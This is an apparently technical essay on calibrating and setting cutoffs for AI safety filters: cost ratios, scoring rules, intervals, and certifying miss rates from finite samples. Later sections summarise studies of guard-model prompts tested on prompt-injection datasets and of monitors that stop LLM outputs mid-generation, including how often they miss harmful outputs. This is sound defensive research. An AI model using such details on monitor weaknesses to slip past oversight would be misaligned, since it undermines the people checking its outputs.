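| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
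| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss every time, and its worst run beat the best run with weighted training in every case except infiltration. Utility rose by a smaller percentage than loss fell in every row except the one weighted by rarity, and for two diseases it did not rise at all. This is expected, because a better probability improves a decision only if it moves across the cutoff. The 27.3% for cats is the difference between two tiny losses, and both models already labelled nearly every image correctly.

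### Choosing and learning

In Autor and colleagues' explanation of the result, the loss controls both which prediction the model makes, given what it has learned from the data, and how much training rewards it for learning more. Weighting sets the prediction correctly but can weaken the reward for learning more.

With 99-to-1 weights, the best prediction is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% chance. Learning to tell these patients apart hardly changes the output, so it hardly lowers the loss. If the two groups are equally large and the model has two classes with weights that average 1, separating the groups reduces the unweighted loss by 0.102 but the weighted loss by only 0.008. Training follows the slope of the loss, so the weighted loss provides much less signal for learning the features that distinguish the groups.

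The effect reverses at very low probabilities. Separating patients with a 0.1% risk from patients with a 2% risk reduces the weighted loss by 0.0060, but the unweighted loss by only 0.0053. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could work better in some settings, particularly where the early stages of learning are very easy. A safety filter might be one of these, since most of the traffic it screens is harmless and it has to separate requests around a low cutoff. But pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the X-ray training data, and weighted training still did worse than unweighted training there.

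I find the experimental result more convincing than the explanation. Autor and colleagues compared the weighted models' outputs without recalibrating them. Some of the difference in loss may therefore come from poor calibration, which a temperature fitted on held-out data could reduce, rather than from weaker learning. Noise may also contribute, because a weight of 99 makes the fit depend heavily on a few rare examples. Autor and colleagues reply that if noise were the cause, unweighted models should do better even without the adjustment, and they don't. But those models were trained on the unweighted loss, so their poor scores on the weighted loss don't rule noise out.

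The result may also matter less for safety filters than the table suggests. The X-ray and CIFAR models chose among many classes, while a filter that separates safe from unsafe is closer to a model that separates pneumonia from everything else. In earlier work on that pneumonia task, three of the four economists found effects in the same direction that were statistically significant but small. None of these experiments involved training a language model. The reported losses also come from the point in training with the best results on the test data, although for pneumonia the adjusted models did better at every stage.

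### When to weight the training

Weighted training clearly beats ignoring the costs. In the pneumonia experiments, unweighted models without adjustment did worst on the weighted loss. A developer whose guard model returns only "safe" or "unsafe" may have good reason to use weights, because the operator can't move the cutoff later. A very small model might also benefit if it can't learn the whole range of probabilities well and has to focus on those near the cutoff, though the experiments didn't test this.

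In other cases the unweighted model is more practical even if the two perform equally well. One model can serve operators and categories of harm with different values of r. An operator who revises r from 20 to 50 changes one number, whereas a weighted model has to be retrained. The weighted model's scores are also easy to mistake for probabilities of harm. If a reader treats the 0.69 in the example above as a probability and applies the 0.048 cutoff for r = 20, the filter counts the cost of a miss twice and flags requests with a true probability as low as 0.0025.

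To test whether weighting helps a safety filter, a developer should train the filter with and without weighting, calibrate both versions on the same held-out traffic, and compare their expected costs at the intended r. Calibrating both removes the main ambiguity in the X-ray comparison. Calibration can also account for costs, but the developer should leave them out here so that any remaining difference comes from what the two models learned.

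## Building the costs into the calibration model and its intervals

A developer who keeps costs out of training can still put them into the calibration model. The developer can choose the calibration model with the lowest expected cost at the intended cutoff, or fit one with a scoring rule that gives most weight to errors near that cutoff. Both methods still estimate the true probability. A third option is to report a cost-weighted estimate, which is deliberately too high or too low because one of those errors does more harm than the other. This estimate can be useful, but an operator who compares it with a cost-based cutoff counts the costs twice, since the cutoff already includes them.

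### Choosing a calibration model by its expected cost

Suppose a developer has two calibration models for the running example, where r is 20 and the cutoff is 0.048. Model A gives 0.05 for the 4,000 requests whose true probability of harm is 0.02. Model B gives 0.50 for the requests that should get 0.30, and 0.90 for those that should get 0.70. Both are correct for all other requests. Model B's errors are larger, but they don't change any decision at this cutoff. Model A's error makes the filter flag 4,000 requests it should allow, which adds 2,320 to the daily cost. A developer who compares expected costs on held-out labelled requests would choose Model B.

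Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) built an early version of this idea in *Operational Calibration*, for neural networks used on data that differs from their training data. They assume that a user gains 1 by acting on a correct prediction, loses u by acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing by ignoring a prediction. The user should therefore act only if confidence is at least u ÷ (1 + u), which is 0.8 when u is 4. For a safety filter, acting would mean allowing a request that the classifier considers safe, and u would be r. Requiring a confidence in "safe" of at least r ÷ (1 + r) is the same as flagging every request with a probability of harm above 1 ÷ (1 + r).

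Their method starts from the network's own confidence and corrects it with a small number of new labels. It groups inputs that the network represents similarly, so that one label also informs the estimates for its neighbours. To choose the next input to label, it looks for the smallest value of

distance between estimated confidence and threshold ÷ standard deviation of the estimate.

The labels therefore go to inputs that are close to the threshold, uncertain, or both. That would suit a filter with a high r, since its operator usually lacks labels near the low cutoff.

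Li and colleagues tested the method on six tasks and reduced the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, by 16% to 79%. The original confidences did worst for a network that was 93% accurate on one image collection but only 47% accurate on another. Their method cut its Brier score from 0.474 to 0.101, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.387. On a task with cropped images, their method also removed about half of the loss due to inaccurate confidence when the threshold was above 0.8. It didn't reduce that loss when u was 0.11 or less, because a user should then accept almost every prediction anyway.

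Expected cost at one cutoff is a coarse criterion for choosing a calibration model. It depends only on which side of the cutoff each item falls, so many models will tie on a small sample, and a single harmful item that crosses the cutoff changes the total by 20. The chosen model may also be wrong for a different r. At r = 1.5, the cutoff is 0.40, and Model B adds 125 to the daily cost while Model A adds nothing.

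### Weighting a scoring rule towards the cutoff

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is an example. If a classifier assigns an item a probability q of being harmful, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the item is harmful and q² if it is harmless.

The Brier score is also an average of error costs over every possible cost ratio. To see this, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that the best cutoff is c. Then add up the costs as c goes from 0 to 1:

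- The filter misses a harmful item at every cutoff above q, for a total cost of (1 − q)² ÷ 2.
- It flags a harmless item at every cutoff below q, for a total cost of q² ÷ 2.

Doubling these totals gives the Brier score. The score weights every cutoff equally, so half the weight falls on cutoffs above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Cutoffs from 0.02 to 0.10, which correspond to cost ratios from 49 down to 9, get only 8% of the weight.

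A developer who knows roughly what r is can replace the equal weights with a function w(c) that is larger near the intended cutoff:

penalty for a harmful item = integral of (1 − c) × w(c) from q to 1

penalty for a harmless item = integral of c × w(c) from 0 to q.

The rule remains proper for any weights because the true probability leads to the best decision at each cutoff. The table shows how much each model's errors add to a day's total penalty when the weights are equal and when the same total weight is spread evenly over cutoffs from 0.02 to 0.10.

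| Calibration model | Added Brier score | Added weighted score | Added cost at r = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A (0.05 instead of 0.02) | 3.6 | 45 | 2,320 |
| B (0.50 instead of 0.30, 0.90 instead of 0.70) | 32 | 0 | 0 |

A has the better Brier score, and B has the better weighted score. Putting all the weight on a single cutoff would turn the weighted score back into expected cost. Spreading the weight over a range of cutoffs makes the score less sensitive to individual items and allows for some doubt about r. But a score with no weight above 0.10 is the same whether the classifier reports 0.30 or 0.95, so an operator whose escalation band ends at 0.8 should put some weight there too.

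Weighting matters most for calibration models with few parameters. Platt scaling fits a line to the log-odds, and if the true relationship is curved, the weights determine where the line is wrong. In contrast, changing the weights shouldn't change an isotonic fit. Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, restate the classical result that isotonic regression minimises a family of losses, the Bregman divergences, at the same time, and the weighted scores above belong to that family.

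Wadekar and Soloff also split the Brier score into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which measures how much outcomes still vary among items with the same report. Both parts affect costs. Suppose a calibration model merged the groups with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 in the running example and reported 0.036 for all 5,000 requests. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but at r = 20 the filter would allow all of these requests, raising the daily cost from 4,560 to 5,660.

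### Reporting a cost-weighted estimate

Some readers use a probability without comparing it with a cutoff. For example, an operator might hire incident staff in proportion to the estimated share of harmful requests. Cases go unhandled if the estimate is too low, and staff are idle if it is too high.

Let Cu be the cost of understating the share by one unit and Co the cost of overstating it by one unit. The true share p is uncertain, and the developer has to report a single number q. Raising q slightly adds Co to the cost, per unit, if p is below q, and saves Cu if p is above q. The developer should keep raising q until the two balance:

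Co × probability that p is below q = Cu × probability that p is above q.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

probability that p is below q = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

The best value to report is therefore the Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) quantile of the developer's probability distribution for p. The table shows this quantile for two labelled samples, assuming a uniform prior, which means the developer considers every value of p equally likely before seeing any labels.

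| Cu : Co | Best report | 100 harmful in 1,000 labelled | 3 harmful in 100 labelled |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 : 1 | median | 0.101 | 0.036 |
| 5 : 1 | 83rd percentile | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| 19 : 1 | 95th percentile | 0.117 | 0.075 |

The size of the adjustment depends on how much labeled data the developer has. At a cost ratio of 19:1, it roughly doubles an estimate based on 100 labels but raises one based on 1,000 labels by only a sixth, and with unlimited data it would vanish. Weighted training, by contrast, shifts a probability by the same amount regardless of how much data there is.

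*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the quantile result to Koenker and Bassett (1978) and Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), and mentions its use in connecting renewable energy to the electricity grid. The right quantile depends on each user's costs, so a cost-weighted estimate that suits one user may be wrong for another.

The result also requires costs that grow in proportion to the error. If the cost instead grows with the square of the error and is the same in both directions, the best report is the mean. *Trading Bias for Precision* (Rice, Lumley and Szpiro, 2008) notes this in its review of decision theory for intervals. Cu ÷ Co also differs from r, because it compares two ways of misstating a probability, while r compares two wrong decisions about a request.

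### Cost-aware calibration and MetaCal

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* applies the quantile result to machine learning. Its measure, expected calibration cost (ECC), modifies expected calibration error (ECE) by multiplying each bin's gap by Cu if the classifier understates the risk and by Co if it overstates it. The paper's example is a hypothetical cancer test on 100 patients, in which understating the risk is five times as costly as overstating it.

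| Patients | Average predicted risk | Actual cancer rate | Contribution to ECE | Contribution to ECC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.0150 | 0.0750 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 100 | | | 0.0675 | 0.1275 |

The ten patients whose risk the classifier understates account for 22% of the ECE but 59% of the ECC.

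The simplest way to lower ECC is to choose the parameters of temperature or Platt scaling by ECC instead of ECE. The paper also introduces an algorithm called MetaCal, modelled on an earlier method for cost-sensitive classification:

1. Draw many random samples, with replacement, from the training data. Train a classifier on each and record the probability it gives to every training item.
2. For each item, sort these probabilities and select the one at the Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) quantile. With 100 classifiers and a 5:1 ratio, that is the 84th from the bottom.
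3. Train a new model to predict the selected values from the items' features.

The experiments use a 5:1 ratio and repeat each test on 100 random splits of the data. The table gives the average ECC. The classifiers for the first five datasets are random forests, and the one for the film reviews uses text features from a language model.

| Data | No calibration | Ordinary Platt scaling | Cost-aware Platt scaling | MetaCal |
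|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 0.128 | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Fetal heart traces | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Customer churn | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| Bank marketing | 0.124 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Film reviews | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.047 |

Cost-aware Platt scaling beat ordinary Platt scaling every time here, though only slightly on the film reviews. MetaCal's results varied least between splits, but on credit card defaults its cost was twice that of no calibration. With single decision trees instead of random forests, MetaCal beat no calibration on all five tabular datasets. On three of them, every form of scaling, cost-aware or not, was worse than no calibration. Using 50 or 200 classifiers in the first step instead of 100 made almost no difference.

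Some of the comparisons are less informative than they look. Isotonic regression had an ECC of 0.45 on credit card defaults with decision trees, compared with 0.01 for no calibration, and the paper attributes this to the method's assumption of equal costs. But a successful isotonic fit would leave small gaps in both directions, which would produce a low ECC at any cost ratio. Overfitting is a more likely cause, since the paper describes fitting isotonic regression to the training data. The search for Platt scaling's parameters covered only positive values of the added constant, so it could not have found the shift of −4.6 that corrects for a base rate of 1%.

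The spread among the resampled classifiers in MetaCal's first step measures only how much the predictions depend on the particular training sample. If all 100 classifiers are overconfident in the same way, their 84th value is overconfident too.

A low ECC doesn't guarantee good decisions, and the paper leaves the effect on classification to future research. Model A, which reports 0.05 instead of 0.02 for 4,000 requests, has an ECC of 0.0012 at 5:1 and adds 2,320 to the daily cost at r = 20. A model that reports 0.049 instead of 0.10 for 1,000 requests has a higher ECC, 0.0026, but changes no decisions. An operator who only needs to allow or flag requests should therefore select a model by expected cost. ECC is more suitable when people will act on the reported value itself.

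The paper extends both approaches to costs that aren't proportional to the error. For example, if the cost grows with the square root of the error, small errors matter relatively more. The quantile formula no longer applies, so MetaCal must find each item's best value numerically. In that setting, MetaCal had the lowest cost on all five tabular datasets with decision trees, but ordinary Platt scaling had a lower cost on the film reviews.

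### Intervals with unequal penalties

The same reasoning gives the endpoints of an interval. In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler analysed intervals as decisions, with penalties for values that fall outside them. Suppose the loss is the width of the interval, plus a for each unit by which the true value falls below the lower end L, plus b for each unit by which it falls above the upper end U:

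loss = (U − L) + a × (shortfall below L) + b × (excess above U).

Raising L by a small amount narrows the interval by the same amount, but adds a times that amount to the penalty if the value is below L. The two effects balance when the probability of a value below L is 1 ÷ a. By the same argument, the probability of a value above U should be 1 ÷ b. The endpoints are therefore the 1/a and 1 − 1/b quantiles. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) gives the equivalent derivation for equal penalties.

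| Penalty below (a) | Penalty above (b) | Endpoints | Coverage | Interval for 3 harmful in 100 |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25th and 75th percentiles | 50% | 0.025 to 0.050 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles | 95% | 0.011 to 0.084 |
| 20 | 200 | 5th and 99.5th percentiles | 94.5% | 0.014 to 0.104 |

The last two intervals have almost the same coverage, but the final one is far less likely to understate the risk. A conventional 95% interval also involves a judgement about costs, because it is optimal under this loss only if a unit of error outside the interval is 40 times as bad as a unit of width. Landon and Singpurwalla (2007), in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, cite the economist Clive Granger's observation that academics nearly always use 95% intervals while practical forecasters seem to prefer 50%.

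Landon and Singpurwalla use costs to choose the coverage in an example about a university that forecasts how many first-year students will return. A wide interval ties up reserves, while a narrow one risks a badly wrong budget. They set the penalty for width to its square root, and penalise a miss below the interval four times as heavily as an equally large miss above it. With these penalties, the best coverage is 88%. But they keep the interval centred on the forecast, so the unequal penalties affect only its width. Under the loss above, unequal penalties would also move the interval to one side.

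A developer who wants an interval with unequal tails has to evaluate it with unequal penalties. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, describe the standard Winkler score, which has equal penalties and has been used in some form in several large forecasting competitions. They show that no symmetric score of the usual kind can reward a forecaster for reporting unequal tails. Under the standard score, a model that correctly reported the 5th and 99.5th percentiles would score worse than one that reported the 2.5th and 97.5th.

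The costs determine only which quantiles of p's distribution to report. The derivation needs that distribution, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't provide one. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that scoring a confidence interval in this way treats the fixed parameter as random and the random endpoints as fixed.

### Counting the costs twice

The main objection to cost-weighted estimates is about how operators use them. Suppose reviewers label 100 requests from one group and find 3 harmful. With a uniform prior, p, the probability that a request from this group is harmful, has a Beta(4, 98) posterior distribution. Its mean is 4 ÷ 102, or 0.039, and its 95th percentile is 0.075.

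At r = 20 the cutoff is 0.048, which is above the group's mean but below its 95th percentile, so the filter should allow the group if it uses the mean and flag it if it uses the percentile. The mean is right for an operator who wants the lowest expected cost, because allowing a request costs 20 × p, and the average of 20 × p is 20 times the average of p, however widely p is spread. The expected cost per request is 0.78 for allowing and 0.96 for flagging, so flagging the group because of the upper percentile adds 0.18 per request, or 23%.

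The 95th percentile already weights understating risk 19 times as heavily as overstating it, and the cutoff then weights a missed harmful request 20 times as heavily as a false flag. The cutoff is the same quantile rule applied to the outcome instead of to p. If a harmless request counts as 0 and a harmful one as 1, the 20/21 quantile of the outcome is 1 exactly when p exceeds 1/21, which is the cutoff for r = 20.

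The size of the distortion depends on the number of labels, which is unrelated to how bad a miss is. With 100 labels, an operator who applies the cutoff to the 95th percentile flags any group with at least 2 harmful items, while applying it to the mean would require at least 4. A group with 2 harmful items in 100 has a mean of 0.029, so flagging it makes sense only if r is at least 33. With 1,000 labels, the same operator flags any group with at least 37 harmful items, which makes sense only if r is at least 25.

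Medical statisticians have had the same argument over decision curves. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) respond to proposals to attach confidence intervals and p-values to net benefit. They argue that someone who has to decide now should take the option with the highest expected utility, whatever the uncertainty, and that sampling variability matters for deciding whether to do more research. Claxton applied similar reasoning to evaluating health care technologies in *The Irrelevance of Inference*.

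Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, considers an innovation that costs $10,000 and has an uncertain benefit. If the estimate of the benefit has a standard error of $10,000, the best rule is to adopt the innovation when the estimate exceeds $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000, the threshold is $20,000. Requiring significance at the usual 5% level would instead set the thresholds at about $19,600 and $196,000. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold under Gelman's rule because a noisier estimate gets less weight relative to the prior, but the increase is much smaller than under a significance test.

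The prior can make the mean cautious as well. If reviewers label only 10 requests and find none harmful, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.083, which is high enough that the filter should flag the group at r = 20. An operator with good reason to expect less harm, such as results from groups with similar scores, should choose a prior that reflects that expectation.

Uncertainty also affects the value of labelling more examples. In the example with 3 harmful in 100, there is a 29% chance that p is above the cutoff, which would make allowing the group a mistake. Learning p exactly would save the equivalent of 0.094 false alarms per request on average. If the group receives 1,000 requests a day, the information is worth up to 94 false alarms a day, or about 2,800 a month, which could justify a few thousand more labels if they are inexpensive. Flagging everything in the meantime would add the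 equivalent of 176 false alarms a day compared with allowing it.

Hidden safety margins can also multiply. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser describe health regulators choosing between two sets of assumptions, one implying 1 cancer per 100,000 people and the other 1 per 10,000. They write that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. A Cato Institute article reports a similar complaint in the US government's 1990 regulatory programme, that the right margin of safety is a value judgement and risk assessors shouldn't conceal it inside a scientific estimate. The operator of a safety filter could add such margins in several places. If the operator doubles the estimates of the chance that a miss leads to harm, the severity of that harm, the share that other safeguards fail to stop, and p itself, the expected cost of allowing a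 request is 16 times too high.

### When to act on a bound

The argument for the mean assumes that the operator cares only about average cost. A risk-averse operator has good reason to look at the upper end of the distribution. Errors about p affect every request in a group at once, so they don't average out over a day. If the group in the example receives 1,000 requests a day, allowing it costs 784 a day on average, but there is a 5% chance that the long-run cost is above 1,500. Flagging it costs 961 on average and cannot cost more than 1,000. An operator who flags the group accepts a higher average cost to avoid the worst case, as someone buying insurance does.

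Such an operator would compare the 95th percentiles of the two costs, which are 1.50 per request for allowing and 0.99 for flagging. This is almost the same as applying the 0.048 cutoff to the 95th percentile of p, so that rule is about right for this operator, even though it double-counts costs for another. But it is appropriate only if the operator wants this protection in addition to whatever r already includes. If r is high because the operator judged one catastrophe to be worse than many small harms with the same total damage, acting on the upper percentile counts that judgement twice.

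Risk aversion can also go too far when there is a chance to learn. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) criticise the US Food and Drug Administration for avoiding drugs with uncertain risks. They argue that, of two drugs with the same expected risk, a regulator that can revise its decision later should prefer the one whose risk is less certain, because it may turn out to be safer than expected. This argument is weaker for a filter, since reviewers can label blocked requests. But reviewers can't learn from blocked requests how often a miss would have led to real harm.

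Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) develop a formal theory of risk-averse decisions in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. Their agent maximises, on average, the utility it can guarantee with probability 1 − α, rather than expected utility. They prove that this agent needs only a prediction set, a list of possible labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The agent should choose the action whose lowest utility across the labels in the set is highest. In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, their algorithm for building the sets gave higher utility than earlier methods at the same level of safety.

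A filter has only two labels, so the theory gives a simple rule. If the set contains only "safe", the filter allows the request. If it contains both labels, allowing could cost r and flagging could cost at most 1, so the filter flags the request whenever r is above 1, whether r is 2 or 200. For a single request with a known probability, the cutoff is α itself, and a tolerance of 5% has the same effect as a cost ratio of 19. An operator who chooses α is therefore implicitly choosing a cost ratio.

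The guarantee can also be too weak when harm is rare. Kiyani and colleagues require it to hold on average over all inputs, not for each one. At a base rate of 1%, a filter that allows everything makes no error on 99% of requests, so it meets a 95% guarantee of the best possible outcome. The guarantee prevents harm only if the tolerance, here 5%, is below the base rate.

Some operators choose actions by their loss bounds because they have promised someone a limit. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) shows that a decision's largest loss over a prediction set is a valid upper bound on its loss, and that choosing the action with the smallest such maximum gives the tightest bound. *Certified Decisions* (2025) proves that all reasonable decisions with a certified loss bound can be made this way, by treating the confidence set as a list of every plausible value. In the example, the operator could certify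 with 95% probability that allowing the group causes a loss of at most 1.5 per request, but could promise without any labels that flagging it causes a loss of at most 1. If a contract or regulator set a limit of 1.2, only flagging would be acceptable, even though its average loss is higher.

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses bounds in this way for a robot that keeps acting only while its predicted confidence that an action is safe exceeds a threshold. The method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin of scores and divides the permitted probability of error among the bins, so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. Bounding a whole filter's error rates requires similar finite-sample calculations.

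The last reason applies to readers who see only the report. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) studies how decision-makers who know only a prediction set and its coverage can minimize their expected loss in the worst case consistent with that coverage. Suppose an operator learns only that p is between 0.011 and 0.084 with 95% probability. The mean could be as high as 0.95 × 0.084 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.13, because the remaining 5% could lie anywhere up to 1. At r = 20, this operator has reason to flag the group, while a colleague who also knows that the mean is 0.039 would allow it. The developer can save the first operator the cost of 176 false alarms a day by printing the mean next to the interval. If the report also includes a cost-weighted estimate, the developer should state its Cu : Co ratio so that nobody mistakenly applies a cost-based cutoff to it.

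## Certifying error rates and expected cost from a finite sample

A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests in a test may miss more in use, because a test sample can understate the true miss rate by chance. An operator who has promised a regulator or customer a limit on misses therefore needs a margin for sampling error. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) studied models that pick one of several options and report a confidence. They let each model act alone whenever its confidence passed a threshold, and set a minimum accuracy for these automatic decisions. Accuracy fell below that target in 147 of 190 evaluations when they used the lowest threshold that met it on the calibration sample, and in none when they chose the threshold with a statistical test.

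The search for the lowest passing threshold stops where the estimated accuracy barely meets the target. The true accuracy at that point is also close to the target, and is about as likely to fall below it as to meet it.

### How many harmful examples a certificate needs

At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest miss rate that would still give a 5% chance of a result at least as good as the observed one. With no misses, the operator needs 299 independent harmful examples to bring the bound below 1%, because a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests would catch all 299 only 4.95% of the time. The operator needs 473 examples if the filter misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

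A filter is likely to pass this test only if its miss rate is well below the limit. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 examples, and even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a filter's miss rate exceeds the limit.

Choosing among several filters requires more test examples, because with many candidates, one may pass by chance. Many hosted language models return a verdict but no score, so Jawad and colleagues have no cutoff to adjust and instead vary the prompt that instructs the model to act as a guard. They divide the permitted 5% chance of wrongly certifying a prompt by the number of candidates, which allows a 0.25% chance for each of 20 prompts. A prompt must then catch all of 597 harmful examples to certify a miss rate below 1%. On four datasets of attacks such as prompt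 injection, the selected prompts stayed within the permitted miss rate on new test data.

### A guarantee on average or for one sample

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use two kinds of guarantee that differ in how they treat an unlucky calibration sample. Conformal risk control limits the average error rate over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. For misses, the operator chooses the highest cutoff that satisfies

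n ÷ (n + 1) × observed miss rate + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of harmful examples and ε is the limit. The left side equals (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1), as if the sample had one more harmful item and the filter had missed it. A cap on false alarms works the same way with harmless examples, except that the operator chooses the lowest cutoff that qualifies.

The high-probability version requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below ε:

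U(cutoff, n, δ) ≤ ε.

The true rate then stays within the limit for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples. Schirmer and colleagues compute U with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, but the Clopper–Pearson bound also works. The table compares the two guarantees for 299 harmful examples and a limit of 1%, assuming continuous scores.

| Guarantee | Misses allowed in the sample | Average true miss rate | Samples that lead to a true rate above 1% |
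|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On average | 2 | 1.0% | 42% |
| With 95% confidence | 0 | 0.33% | 5% |

The guarantee on average suits a company that calibrates hundreds of filters, one for each customer, and cares about the total number of misses, because filters that exceed the limit are offset by those that stay below it. An operator with a single filter has no others to offset a bad calibration, so a 42% chance of exceeding the limit may be too high. Lowering the cutoff to reduce that chance lets through two thirds fewer harmful requests on average, but causes more false alarms.

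### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

Schirmer and colleagues tested both guarantees on monitors that score a model's output step by step and can stop it partway. The monitor raises an alarm when the safety score first falls below a threshold. Each step is another chance for a false alarm, so they calibrated on whole outputs, counting a safe output as a false alarm if its score fell below the threshold at any step.

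One test used solutions to math problems and treated wrong answers as "unsafe" outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model rated each step. The other tests used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, scored by Llama Guard, and FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, scored by a small model its developers had trained on that dataset. For comparison, Schirmer and colleagues ran two versions of the e-valuator, an existing method that trains a separate estimator for each step and accumulates evidence that the output is going wrong.

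The simple threshold monitors kept false alarms within their limits on every dataset. One version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. It also caught the most wrong answers there at low limits, so part of its advantage came from exceeding the limit. The simple monitors raised the alarm earlier, after about half of a wrong solution. They caught more errors under the guarantee that holds on average than under the other guarantee, as expected from its looser threshold.

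A limit on false alarms does not control how many harmful outputs the monitor catches. The share caught was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations. The quality of the score mattered most. With a false-alarm limit of 30% on Mistral's solutions, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong answers when it used scores from the model that rated each step, but only about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities.

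Schirmer and colleagues also limited misses on the mathematics problems. Misses stayed within the limit, but a low limit led to a high false-alarm rate, particularly for Claude. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But the false-alarm rate is measured only among correct solutions, so having more of them doesn't directly raise the rate. Claude's few mistakes may be harder to spot.

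### Capping one error or pricing both

Neyman–Pearson classification needs a cap on one error rate, whereas the cost ratio r puts a price on both errors. If the operator knows how scores are distributed among harmful and harmless requests, every cap corresponds to a price. Scott (2005), in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, shows that the slope of the ROC curve at the cap determines how much detection the operator gives up by not allowing slightly more false alarms. With base rate b, the implied cost ratio is

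r = (1 − b) ÷ (b × slope at the cap).

Suppose the operator in the running example caps false alarms at 0.2%, or 198 a day. The 0.50 cutoff produces 110 of them. The other 88 would come from the group with a probability of 0.30, where the filter raises 2.3 false alarms for each miss it prevents. An operator who considered a miss more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm would flag the whole group, so the cap implies a ratio of at most 2.3. The cap also leaves at least 37% of harmful requests undetected.

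The implied cost ratio depends on the base rate. With the same ROC curve and a base rate of 0.1%, the same cap would imply that a miss is at most 23.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A round-number cap that sounds prudent can imply an odd ratio. To meet a 1% cap on misses, for example, this classifier would have to flag about 88,000 of its 100,000 daily requests, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 1,170 times as bad as a false alarm.

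With a finite sample, a cap on an error rate no longer corresponds as closely to a cost ratio. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) examines the common shortcut of trying several cost ratios and keeping a classifier whose error on held-out data is just below the cap. In the paper's simulations, the true error was not reliably below the cap even when the held-out error was.

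A certified cap has the opposite problem, because its safety margin changes the implied cost ratio. Suppose the cap on false alarms is 0.5% and the operator has labels for 1,000 harmless requests. The 0.20 cutoff meets the cap, with a true false-alarm rate of 0.46%. But its Clopper–Pearson bound is below 0.5% only if the sample contains at most one false alarm, which has a 5% chance of happening. The operator will nearly always have to use a cutoff of 0.50 or higher, which suits a cost ratio below 2.3, while 0.20 suits ratios from 2.3 to 9. At r = 5, using 0.50 instead of 0.20 adds 400 to the daily cost. The shortage of labels makes the operator accept more misses, even though misses are as serious as before.

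### When a cap is the better choice

Scott argues that for problems such as detecting network intrusions, people find it more natural to cap false positives than to assign costs. A cap also doesn't require a base rate, which training data often misrepresent. Li and colleagues add that nobody can ethically put a cost on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Caps are also easier to audit, because a regulator can check a cap on misses with only a sample of harmful requests and doesn't have to agree with the company about r. And some caps reflect a real jump in cost. If a contract ends when false alarms exceed 0.2%, the false alarm that crosses the cap costs far more than the one before it.

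Without such a limit, a cap has a strange effect on costs, because it makes the 198th false alarm free and the 199th unacceptable. Scott acknowledges that many practitioners would exceed a cap slightly if doing so prevented many misses, and proposes a score that allows this:

score = (false-alarm rate above the cap) ÷ cap + miss rate.

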